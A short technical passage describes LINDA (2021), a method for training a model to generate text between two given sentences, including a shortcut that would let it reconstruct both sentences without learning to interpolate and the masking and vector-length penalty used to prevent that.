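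*LINDA* (2021) trains a model to generate texts between two given sentences, and describes how such a model could recover both sentences perfectly but fail to interpolate usefully. The encoder could give every sentence its own set of vectors, so that the decoder could recover both sentences from the sum of their vectors without the model learning anything about what lies between them. To discourage this, the training method borrows from masked language modelling, in which a model fills in missing words, and penalises long hidden vectors so that those of different sentences lie closer together.
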